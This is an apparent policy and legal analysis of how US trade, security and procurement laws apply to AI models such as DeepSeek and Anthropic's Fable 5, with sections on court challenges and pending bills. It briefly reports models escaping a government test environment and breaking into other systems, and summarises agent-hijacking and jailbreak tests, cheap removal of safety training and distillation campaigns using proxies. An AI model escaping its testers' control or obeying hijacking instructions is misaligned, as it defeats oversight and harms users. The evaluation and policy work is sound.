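Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, which give instructions to a machine and mean nothing to a human reader. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours strict limits on advanced AI, and they wrote the paper to find restrictions that courts would uphold. A publisher could answer that the First Amendment plainly protects digital music files, which nobody can read either. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a music file holds a finished work and a weight file does not. Researchers who publish weights for others to examine have a stronger claim than companies that use them to run a service.

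#### Outputs

Mark and Scher expect courts to protect text that people write with a model's help, but to deny the model any rights of its own. American users also have a right to receive information, which the Supreme Court recognised in 1965 when it struck down a law that made people ask the post office to deliver foreign propaganda addressed to them. Judges have been cautious about developers' own claims to speech rights. In a 2025 suit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to hold at that early stage that a chatbot's output was speech, but let the company raise its users' First Amendment rights.

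In the Fable case, the government's best reply would be that it wanted to stop hacking, and that an order about working attack tools has nothing to do with ideas. That argument would probably get the order intermediate scrutiny, under which it still could not burden much more speech than necessary. A ban that ended contract drafting and homework help along with hacking would be hard to defend if Commerce could have restricted only the dangerous functions.

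#### Prior restraint

Courts presume that a prior restraint, an order that forbids speech before it happens, is unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government failed to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War, and Justice Potter Stewart asked for proof of "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Mark and Scher think a scheme to classify AI research would face that test. They call a licence requirement for releasing a model an administrative prior restraint, and expect courts to be more lenient towards it.

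Even a lenient court would look for safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required a film censor to decide quickly and bear the burden of going to court, and it required prompt review by a judge. The June letter included none of these safeguards. The government would reply that *Freedman* concerns officials who judge content, while it was licensing a product for its capabilities. The Court has asked for less in that kind of licensing, but it still expects standards clear enough for a judge to apply. The letter stated no threshold, which would hurt Commerce under either test.

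### Deference after *Loper Bright*

For forty years, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended this practice, known as *Chevron* deference, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* on June 28, 2024. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, although an agency's view may still persuade them. This change directly affects disputes over whether DeepSeek's weights are "information" or whether a free download involves a foreign "interest".

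National security orders fall outside *Loper Bright* in two ways. First, Congress often leaves the judgment to an official. When a regulation lets BIS act on an "unacceptable risk", or a statute lets the President find a "significant threat", the dispute is about that judgment rather than the meaning of a word. Second, judges defer heavily to the government's predictions about foreign threats, as the Supreme Court did in *TikTok v. Garland*, and *Loper Bright* did not change that.

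*Loper Bright* limits export controls even less. The Court based that decision on section 706 of the APA, which tells judges to decide all relevant questions of law, and section 4821 exempts ECRA functions from section 706. A challenger may therefore have to show a plain violation, not merely that another reading is better than Commerce's. That would give Commerce more protection than *Chevron* did.

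Commerce might also ask a court to defer to its reading of its own regulations, which remains possible under *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019). But the reading has to be the agency's official and considered position, and fair to people who relied on the old one. The June letter is unlikely to qualify because it went against BIS's published advice on remote access.

### Which orders would probably survive

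Orders about the government's own purchases are the least likely to be overturned. The statute behind the DeepSeek removal order is broad, the supplier probably has no constitutional rights, and the government is choosing what to run on its own machines. The challenge most likely to succeed would come from an American software company affected without warning by the clause on third-party products. The exclusion of Anthropic under section 4713 is less secure, because it depends on a divided ruling that the full D.C. Circuit may reconsider.

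The November chip rule should also survive a court challenge, because it plainly controls an item and section 4821 bars most lawsuits against it. A CFIUS order to sell a stake would be almost impossible to overturn on its merits, as long as the committee first handed over its unclassified evidence.

The outcome of a challenge to a Commerce ban on DeepSeek's app is harder to predict. Judges would accept a reasonable finding that prompts sent to China are at risk, so the main threat to the ban is the exemption for informational materials. Since *Loper Bright*, judges owe no deference to the government's narrow reading of that exemption. The ban would have roughly even odds of surviving if officials relied only on data and security concerns, and worse odds if they cited the app's censored answers. A designation under the app law would avoid the exemption but would probably fail because of that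 law's definition of social media.

An order forbidding a private company to run weights it had already downloaded would probably fail in court. No foreigner has an obvious interest in the copy, the company could assert its own constitutional rights, and First Amendment arguments are strongest for published files.

The June letter has one of the weakest legal bases of these orders, but it is also among the best protected from judicial review. If Anthropic had sued promptly, its most likely win would have been access to the unclassified evidence. A ruling restoring service to customers outside the listed countries was possible but somewhat less likely than not. Customers would have had a weaker chance in court than Anthropic. Commerce lifted the order within three weeks, which ensured that nobody got a ruling.

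## Whether these powers fit the risks of AI models

A court can uphold an order that does little about the danger that prompted it. Existing trade and security laws regulate events such as exports, purchases and investments, but a model usually causes harm in other ways, such as when a user sends it a secret, a rival copies its abilities, or a criminal gets working attack code from it.

The table pairs the dangers that officials and developers cite most often with the existing law that comes closest to restricting each cause.

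| Danger | Cause | Closest existing law | What that law misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts reaching a foreign government | Users' text goes to servers under that government's jurisdiction | ICTS rule | Little, if Commerce bans the hosting company |
| Hidden flaws | Training, whether by accident or design | Purchasing orders | Private users' copies, and flaws in American models |
| Manipulated answers | Training, or filters on the hosted service | ICTS rule, subject to the informational materials exemption | Copies in which no foreigner has an interest |
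| Help with cyberattacks or weapons | The model's abilities, with weak safeguards | Export controls on particular answers | American users, and published weights |
| Theft of weights | A break-in or a dishonest employee | Export controls; CFIUS conditions on foreign investors | Poor security at the developer |
| Distillation | Huge numbers of questions through ordinary accounts | IEEPA sanctions | Customers who hide their identity |
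| A model acting outside its developer's control | The model's behaviour and the systems it can reach | None | Everything |

The law is well suited to the flow of prompts to China, because the company Commerce would ban is also the one receiving the data. It is poorly suited to most other dangers, because it depends on a person's nationality, a company's ownership, a border crossing or a place of manufacture, while the danger depends largely on what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. In June 2026, officials worried about a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards that would work for anyone, but their order applied only to foreigners. If Anthropic had been able to check its customers' nationality, the order would have cut off law-abiding foreigners while letting American criminals keep using the model.

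Export controls are also poorly suited to preventing the theft of model weights. They penalize sending controlled weights abroad without a licence, but hackers ignore licensing rules, and the EAR set no security standard for developers' servers.

Officials also can't infer much from a developer's nationality about which models might act outside their developers' control. Moonshot's Kimi K3 got out of a British government test environment, according to an American security firm cited in The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026), and similar breaches have involved Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Such incidents can happen without an export, a foreign owner or a federal purchase.

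### Government tests of Chinese models

The Commerce Department's AI testing centre is called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In September 2025 it published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* contains three findings about safety:

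- Hijacking: an agent is a model that carries out tasks with tools such as email. Testers gave agents malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to obey than agents built on leading American models. In a simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' passwords.
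- Jailbreaks: with a common technique, testers got the same DeepSeek model to respond to 94 percent of openly malicious requests. The American models responded to 8 percent.
- Propaganda: the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives.

These large differences make a model's Chinese origin a useful warning sign. Commerce had an interest in the result, since Lutnick used the announcement to declare that "American AI dominates", but other laboratories can repeat such tests on the published weights. The jailbreak result does not show that foreign control caused the weakness. A developer in any country can do too little to teach a model to refuse. A rule about refusals would also cover a careless American company, but none of the eight laws contains one.

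CAISI's tests also show how quickly Chinese models have improved. In the September 2025 comparison, the best American model solved over 20 percent more software and hacking tasks than DeepSeek's best. CAISI found Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released that November, only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's model. By May 2026, according to CAISI, DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the leading American models. CAISI had found DeepSeek more expensive to run in 2025, but V4 was cheaper than a comparable American model, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven benchmarks, so companies now have a stronger financial reason to use Chinese models.

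### Safeguards that users can remove

A developer that hosts its model keeps the safeguards on its own servers and can repair them, but publishing the weights puts the safeguards in a file that users control. In 2023, Pranav Gade and colleagues undid the safety training of one version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200, and the model kept its general abilities. Many users of the DeepSeek model that CAISI tested would not need to undo its safety training, because an ordinary jailbreak gets past most of its refusals.

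Once someone has published an equally capable model, users who can't get an answer from the hosted service can get it elsewhere. The think tank CNAS reaches this conclusion about Chinese models in its 2026 report *Red Lines*. A summary in 虎嗅网's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), which accompanies a Chinese translation of the report, says that open release leaves Washington unable to control these models directly. It also says that DeepSeek R1 scored 38.6 percent on a virology test, against a human average of 22.6 percent. Such knowledge helps vaccine researchers as well as people who want to build a weapon, and anyone who downloads R1 has it.

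The same is true of American open weights. Users can download OpenAI's gpt-oss, one of the American models in the CAISI comparison, for free and retrain it just as easily to remove its refusals. Export controls don't cover it because its weights are published.

The value of an order against a closed American model therefore depends partly on how far behind the open models are. The evidence on hacking is mixed. Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that K3 scored 32.2 percent in a joint British and American assessment in July, while the best American models averaged 76.2 percent. But CAISI based its estimate of K3's hacking ability on a single benchmark of 41 tasks, all about exploiting software flaws, so the estimate is very uncertain. The House Homeland Security Committee reported that by November, Zhipu's open model roughly matched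 Mythos Preview at building hacking tools.

If open models trail by four to eight months, an order like the one in June could keep a new hacking ability out of general use for about that long, giving software companies time to fix the flaws that the model can find. After that, the order would mainly restrict the American company's customers, since a determined attacker could download an open substitute.

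### The September 2026 advisory on distillation

Distillation can produce such a substitute faster. On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of copying American models on an industrial scale. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, formerly called Zhipu. The agencies say that since late 2024 the six have extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. They describe distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy.

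In outline, the method works like this:

1. The company gets access through the American developer's own interface, a cloud provider, or an aggregator that passes requests to many models and hides who sent them. Proxies known as "transfer stations" get around the developers' geographic blocks. Teams also share premium subscriptions bought in bulk.
2. It asks questions chosen to draw out a particular skill, such as programming or legal work. Some prompts ask the model to imagine and narrate the reasoning behind an answer it has already given, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.
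3. If the developer blocks one route, software switches to another automatically. The company also checks the quality of the answers, in case the developer has begun to spoil them.
4. It trains its own model on the answers.

An account used to distill a model may look ordinary on its own. According to Just Security, Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, which used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of roughly 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach without distilling anything.

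The accusation is detailed, but some of its dates are odd. The agencies write that DeepSeek collected data for its R1 and V3 models between late 2024 and mid-2025, yet their list of the models it targeted includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out after mid-2025 and many months after R1. Later updates to DeepSeek's models may explain part of this. The agencies allege only that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the accusations as an attack on the country's AI development. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* points out that developers and open-source groups often distil models for legitimate purposes, which the agencies accept.

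The older laws are poorly suited to distillation because they depend on knowing who the customer is, and companies use proxies to hide that. The developers' terms of use already forbid this access, so a company willing to break them may not be deterred by an American sanction. Sanctions could still affect the intermediaries, because an American cloud provider that serves a sanctioned company can owe civil penalties even if it did not know who the customer was. That would give the provider a strong reason to check its customers' identities.

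The agencies did not propose using any of the eight laws. They recommended that American developers take three voluntary steps:

- detect suspicious use, such as new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage;
- subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers;
- share what they learn with other developers, cloud companies and aggregators.

The Next Web objects that if a developer altered answers, any customer it wrongly suspected would get worse results and have no way to know. Earlier, in May, Uren (2026) doubted in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* that the government's plans would worry Chinese laboratories.

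If the agencies are right that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train K3, the June export order has one advantage over these measures, because it probably stopped Moonshot from collecting more data during the shutdown. Moonshot released K3 on July 16, 37 days after Fable 5 came out, and Fable 5 was unavailable for 18 of those days, so Moonshot had less than three weeks of access. But the order could do this only because Anthropic cut off everyone. An order that exempted Americans, and that Anthropic could enforce by checking locations, would have left the transfer stations open.

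Distillation also weakens the American developer's safeguards. In April, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned that copying can strip out a model's guardrails, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). He was referring to guardrails for ideological neutrality, but a company that trains on another model's useful answers can also leave out the refusals, then publish the weights, as Moonshot did with K3.

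### DeepSeek's app and an isolated copy

The mismatch between law and risk is clearest when the same model runs in two places. An American company could copy the weights of DeepSeek's R1 onto a server in Virginia with no internet connection. Homeland Security named five risks in its July 2026 order against DeepSeek, Commerce's testers found three, and the security company CrowdStrike found one more in its 2025 test of code written by R1.

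| Stated risk | Raised by | DeepSeek's hosted service | Isolated server in Virginia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese security services can reach the company's servers | Homeland Security | Yes | No |
| Opening an account gives up personal data | Homeland Security | Yes | No |
| Prompts go to China | Homeland Security | Yes | No |
| The iPhone app has security flaws | Homeland Security | Yes | No |
| The model itself may contain malware or other flaws | Homeland Security | Yes | Yes, but malware could not send data out |
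| Attackers can hijack agents | Commerce | Yes | Reduced, since an agent could not send email or download anything |
| The model answers malicious requests | Commerce | Yes | Yes, for people who can use the server |
| Answers repeat misleading party narratives | Commerce | Yes | Yes |
| Code on politically sensitive subjects is less secure | CrowdStrike | Probably | Yes |

Four of the nine risks disappear, and isolation reduces three others. The biased answers and the insecure code remain in full, because they come from training. (A company that hosts the model can add filters, so the two versions may not behave identically.)

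According to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026), Homeland Security's reasons mostly concern the hosted service, as do sources its order cites, such as DeepSeek's privacy policy and a security company's analysis of the iPhone app. The Center for Internet Security's *DeepSeek* reports that researchers found what appeared to be a deliberately hidden backdoor in DeepSeek's code, with links to servers that the Chinese government controls. A computer without an internet connection could not contact those servers.

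Federal orders can restrict a low-risk use of the model while leaving a riskier one unregulated. If the isolated server belongs to a civilian federal agency, the July order requires the agency to remove the model or obtain an exception. A contractor that uses such a copy to perform a federal contract may be bound too. The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) notes that Homeland Security's order does not cover private use. No order applies to a private company with no government work, so an accountant who types a client's tax return into the app violates no federal order, although every risk on Homeland Security's list is present.

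Homeland Security can defend the strict rule for agencies because a ban is simpler than checking that each copy is isolated. It cannot use purchasing law against the accountant. The order may also have prevented little direct use. FedScoop's *Federal workers rarely seek DeepSeek, but it’s happened* found a single attempt to reach DeepSeek at the Agriculture Department over several months of 2025, and some agencies already blocked it on their networks. The order is likely to have most of its practical effect on products that contain DeepSeek's model under another name.

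### Foreign control as a danger in itself

Supporters of the existing laws have a good answer to part of this criticism. DeepSeek can change its hosted chatbot after testing, and Chinese law would still oblige the company to help state intelligence. Ownership would therefore remain part of the danger even if the chatbot became better at refusing harmful requests.

Ownership also matters more when testing is unreliable. The House Homeland Security Committee found that Chinese models can differ from others in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. For example, a normal programming test could miss the insecure code that CrowdStrike reported, because the test would not mention Falun Gong. If testers cannot rule out a planted flaw, a power company has reason to care who trained the model.

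BIS can also impose technical requirements by attaching conditions to export licences, and this would reach nearly every large American developer because nearly all of them sell abroad. It could require outside testing of safeguards, identity checks by resellers or limits on bulk use before it allowed foreign sales. A developer would probably also apply many of these changes to its American service. Such conditions would fit the danger far better than a ban on foreigners. They would work only if a court accepted that remote access is an export, or if the developer accepted them without a legal challenge. They would do nothing about a developer that published its weights.

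The outbound investment rule sets computing thresholds for Chinese AI systems, which shows that a rule issued under an emergency power can include a technical standard. These thresholds measure the computation used in training, which is only a rough guide to a model's abilities. Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, makes it less reliable. A company that does this can gain abilities without doing all the computation that first produced them, so its model may stay under a threshold even when its abilities would justify regulating it. The NSA, CISA and FBI argue that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it omits the data taken from American models.

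BIS could avoid that problem by basing the threshold on test results, such as the share of malicious requests a model answers. CAISI already tests safeguards as well as abilities, as it did for Z.AI's GLM-5.2. But the tests would have to be much more reliable than some now in use. A developer that lost a licence over a score like K3's, which came from 41 tasks of a single type, would have good grounds to dispute it.

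## Speed, discretion and whether Congress can act in time

Reliable tests take time to build, and the main argument for using the older laws is that officials can act under them in the meantime. Five measures against technology companies show how far that is true. The table gives the number of days from the event that prompted each measure to the decision, and from the decision to the measure's first effect.

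| Measure | What prompted it | Days to the decision | Days from decision to effect | Days until the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export letter to Anthropic | Release of Fable 5, June 9, 2026 | 3 | 0 | 0, because Anthropic announced it |
| Kaspersky ban | Commerce review opened in 2021 | More than 900 | 30 for new sales, 101 for updates | 0 |
| Drone listing | Act of Congress setting a one-year deadline, December 2024 | About 360 | 1 | 1 |
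| App law | Bill introduced March 5, 2024 | 50 | 270 | 0 |
| DeepSeek removal order | Release of R1, January 20, 2025 | 550 | 0 | 87 |

The starting points are debatable. In September 2017, Homeland Security told civilian agencies to remove Kaspersky software, nearly seven years before Commerce's ban. Trump first ordered ByteDance in August 2020 to give up TikTok's American assets, so Congress had spent years on the problem before it passed the app law in 50 days.

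Only the letter to Anthropic, which had no waiting period, was fast from start to finish. The ICTS rule and the app law both have waiting periods built in. The FCC listed foreign drones a day after security officials made their finding, but those officials had used nearly all of the year Congress gave them.

The DeepSeek order bound agencies as soon as Homeland Security issued it, but the department took 18 months to decide. Texas banned DeepSeek from state devices within two weeks of R1's release. EconoTimes reports that the department filed the public notice on October 19, 87 days after the date on the order. Secretary Mullin may have directed the exclusion earlier, in a June 26 letter reported by CyberScoop. If so, the public waited 115 days. The published order does not explain the discrepancy between the two dates.

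### What fast action cost

The letter left every Fable 5 customer without service for 18 days. If Anthropic had only 90 minutes, as Legion alleged, it had no time to warn them. The shutdown also undercut another administration policy. In July 2025, Trump had set up a programme to sell allies ready-made packages of American chips, software and models, with faster export licences and federal credit. Dean Ball told Axios that abruptly cutting off foreign users from America's best models showed that the strategy behind the programme was "no longer relevant to decision makers". At the G7 summit that week, leaders were discussing "tech sovereignty", the idea that countries should not depend on American companies for AI.

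Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese developers sell competing models abroad. This is plausible because a foreign hospital can run a downloaded model without worrying that the US government will cut off access. But Fable 5 returned within three weeks, too soon to show whether buyers would switch suppliers permanently.

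Companies also had trouble finding out what the government wanted. The letter's text did not become public for four days, and it set no standard that another developer could follow. Axios described the result as a "shadow AI policy", in which companies had to deal with personalities and politics as much as rules. Officials disagreed with each other, so a developer that satisfied one might not satisfy another. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved in AI, while Treasury Secretary Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross had shown too little urgency.

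If the bypass was as dangerous as Sacks believed, an 18-day outage was reasonable to keep a powerful hacking tool from the public. But the danger didn't justify the secrecy, because Commerce could have published its letter as soon as it sent it, along with the conditions for lifting the restrictions. Homeland Security could likewise have published the DeepSeek order on the day it took effect.

### Delay as a choice

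Discretion also lets officials hold back. On June 18, six days after the Anthropic letter, *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026) reported that the White House had kept DeepSeek off the Entity List ahead of Trump's meeting with the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, even though the interagency panel had approved listing it. The administration cut off an American company's models partly because Chinese military intelligence might obtain them, but did not blacklist a Chinese company that officials suspected of helping China's military and intelligence services.

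Export controls serve foreign policy as well as security, and a president negotiating with Beijing may gain more by holding back a listing than by publishing it. That is a fair defence of the decision, but it weakens the claim that officials need unreviewed power because security threats can't wait. Officials did wait in this case, and no published standard explains why one risk was urgent and the other could be traded in negotiations.

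The administration faced a similar complaint about chips. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, rents computing power to Chinese customers, and investigators suspect it of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, Associated Press, 2026) reports that Commerce began investigating in 2024 and that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in mid-2025. In November 2026, Bessent said that Commerce had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to the company. Trump suggested that Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China. Commerce and the Justice Department replied that they had inspected Megaspeed and opened a criminal investigation. BIS could have sent Nvidia the kind of letter it later sent Anthropic.

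Diplomacy does not always delay action. BIS announced its rule on remote use of chips on November 16, the day Trump left for Asia to meet Xi again. In *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, Dille (2026) called it the first policy response to the Nvidia scandal, which had led to chief executive Jensen Huang's resignation the week before. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), Representative Moolenaar welcomed the rule and said China had been exploiting such loopholes "for years". BIS already had the powers it used to write the rule throughout those years.

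### The June 2026 executive order

Ten days before the Anthropic letter, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a gentler way to examine advanced models. Much of it concerns the defence of government computers, but section 3 deals with models that could help hackers. The White House gave agencies 60 days, until August 1, to design a review that works roughly as follows:

1. Agencies develop classified tests of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.
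2. The director of the National Security Agency decides, after consulting other officials, whether a model is a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask for this decision while it is still working on the model.
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

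Just Security points out that the 30 days end when the developer releases the model to trusted partners, though many people describe this as a 30-day review before public release. The order does not define a trusted partner or limit how long the model can stay with that group. Officials could still ask a developer that followed every step to postpone the public launch indefinitely.

The review measures only hacking ability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not become a covered model on that ground. A developer cannot enforce the 30-day limit in court, because the order creates no legal rights against the government.

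The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies further weaknesses. Major developers might decline to take part, or 30 days might be too short to find a problem. If the government collects sensitive details about the most capable models, hackers will have a reason to attack its systems.

### Whether developers can refuse

Under Section 3(c), the order does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* interprets this as a rejection of an "FDA for AI", modelled on the agency that approves medicines. It adds that the same section creates a government test of whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, which a compulsory system would need.

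When Trump signed the order, Ball argued that it would really create an involuntary approval system. In his June 26 post for the Foundation for American Innovation, he wrote that the limits on Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had proved him right. In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, Lee (2026) thought that OpenAI's case settled whether the government was singling out Anthropic or adopting a policy for the whole industry.

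OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on June 26 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, opened his announcement with "Bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. The Center for American Progress cites a July 8 Axios report that the administration had approved a broad release. The government's request therefore delayed the public launch by at least 12 days.

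OpenAI clearly did not want the delay, but Conner's inference that it complied out of fear is less certain. The company sells to the government and had its own reasons to stay on good terms with it. An executive had also told Politico that no laboratory should decide such matters alone, and no account of the request mentions an explicit threat. Still, a reasonable company would have weighed the risk of an export letter even if no official mentioned it.

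Officials influenced the Anthropic and OpenAI releases before the voluntary framework existed. Agencies had until August to design it, Commerce restricted Anthropic under export law, and OpenAI answered a direct request. This timing complicates a common description of these events, given in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* (Reddy, 2026), that within weeks the government had used the voluntary system to shape the release of two of the most powerful models.

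The government's denial that it runs a licensing system is accurate if it refers only to the executive order. Section 3(c) limits what officials can do under that section, while section 5 preserves the powers that agencies have under other laws, including Commerce's power over exports. A developer may decline the review without breaking any rule, but an agency that wanted the review can then restrict its foreign sales. If the developer, like Anthropic, cannot separate foreign users from American ones, it loses its American sales too.

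This pressure is strongest on developers that sell closed models worldwide. It is much weaker on developers that publish their models' weights, and it does not affect Chinese developers.

Two criticisms of the review are unlikely to both be true. If developers can safely refuse it, dangerous models may go unexamined, as the Congressional Research Service fears. If the threat of an export letter makes every developer take part, few American closed models will go unexamined, but officials will have created a compulsory system that Congress never approved. OpenAI's conduct better supports the second possibility, though it is only one case.

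The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and did not publish it. The Center for American Progress reports that several senators wrote to ask for details. In November, The Information's "Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework" reported that officials were still withholding them. There is a clear reason to classify the tests, since publishing them would help a developer train a model to pass and might show hackers what to try. The government could separately publish the rules on who becomes a trusted partner, how long the partners' head start lasts and how a developer can dispute a decision, since doing so wouldn't carry those risks.

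### Remote access and the defence bill

Congress has moved faster on foreign access to American technology than on the safety of American models. In April 2025, Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department regulate foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. The House passed it 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The Senate sent it to the Banking Committee. A Senate version by David McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, had been before that committee since December 17, 2025, according to wtfvote.us' *Remote Access Security Act*.

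Congress's *Remote Access Security Act* would add remote access to the activities that ECRA controls, alongside exports, filling the gap that made the June letter so doubtful. Remote access means a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from somewhere other than the item's location, if the Secretary of Commerce determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. A Canadian lawyer who sends questions to a model in Virginia would fit that definition, as long as the model counts as an item. The wording would also cover a French student who uses the model from Boston.

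The bill would do much less for a company that wanted to contest an order. Commerce would have to keep two congressional committees informed about planned regulations, but would not need their approval. The bill does not amend section 4821, which exempts export decisions from ordinary judicial review. If it had been law in June, it would have given Commerce a much better answer to the claim that a chat session is not an export, but it would not have improved Anthropic's access to the evidence.

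In December the idea gained a faster route through the annual defence authorisation act. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, gave his first public backing to a group of chip bills that lawmakers wanted in the defence package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that these bills would:

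- bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips;
- restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in overseas data centres, in language that McCormick backed;
- require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sold abroad;
- limit sales and servicing of foreign chipmaking machines.

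Faisal describes the remote-access language as concerning chips. If the final act is worded that way, Congress will have supported the approach of BIS's November rule while leaving open whether foreigners' use of a model is an export. The Center for American Progress wants the same kind of check on orders against models as the chance to block individual licences. None of these measures was law on December 4, though Congress has passed a defence authorisation act every year for more than half a century.

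### Bills about models

Several members have proposed powers that deal with models directly:

- Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, sponsors a bipartisan bill under which Homeland Security could order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). It dates from July.
- The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, also dates from July. Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, describes it as potentially the country's first comprehensive framework for overseeing the most advanced models.
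- Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, have a safety bill. In mid-September they were pressing congressional leaders for a vote, as Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported.
- Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to introduce his own kill-switch bill on September 16. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on his bill, Hawley's or Bernie Sanders's.
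- Sanders, a Vermont independent, proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

Bipartisan negotiations in the Senate came closest to a compromise. On September 10, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce a bill the following week. Stan (2026) described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models. By September 29 the talks had stalled, and Everett and Gold (2026) doubted in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that a bill would appear before the November election.

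Congress had enacted none of these proposals by early December. Any that do not pass before its term ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the new Congress. The defence bill is the only measure here with a strong chance of passing in time, and its AI provisions mainly concern chips.

### Whether the old powers help or hinder legislation

Using older laws has sometimes led Congress to write better ones. Emergency orders on outbound investment and TikTok preceded legislation and gave lawmakers something specific to approve or correct.

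The same could happen with models. Lieu's bill and the FRONTIER Act came within seven weeks of the Anthropic letter, and the Center for American Progress treats both as early attempts to deal with the problems the letter raised. But the letter was not the only cause. Axios noted in June that the House already had a bipartisan AI safety bill, and in September Solender attributed the renewed interest to panic about AI. Over the summer, several developers had disclosed that their models had broken into other systems.

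The existing powers may also slow Congress down. An administration that can stop a model by letter has little reason to ask for a statute limiting that power. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that agreement was hard to reach while Trump remained opposed to regulation, even though his officials were already deciding when models could launch. Just Security argues that the largest developers may also prefer informal dealings with the White House, because they have access to officials that smaller rivals lack. However, Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked for some form of compulsory evaluation.

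Commerce also removed a source of pressure to seek legislation when it withdrew the letter. The TikTok orders failed in court, so anyone who still wanted a ban had to go to Congress. No court ruled on the Anthropic letter, so officials can still believe that it was lawful and that they could send another.

Neither effect seems large. In September the president's opposition, the approaching election and the dispute over state laws were more immediate obstacles to a bill on models. The measures that did advance targeted China, and members of both parties find such measures easier to support. Commerce's rule on remote use of chips did not reduce that support, since Scott endorsed the chip bills 17 days after BIS announced the rule.

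The argument for acting without Congress because of speed was strongest on June 12, when no law on models existed and officials believed a dangerous model was already in public use. By December 5, Congress had had 176 days to write such a law. It passed the app law in 50 days, once the president and both parties wanted it. An official who faces another dangerous model next year will still need a way to stop it within hours, but will find it harder to argue that there was no time to legislate.
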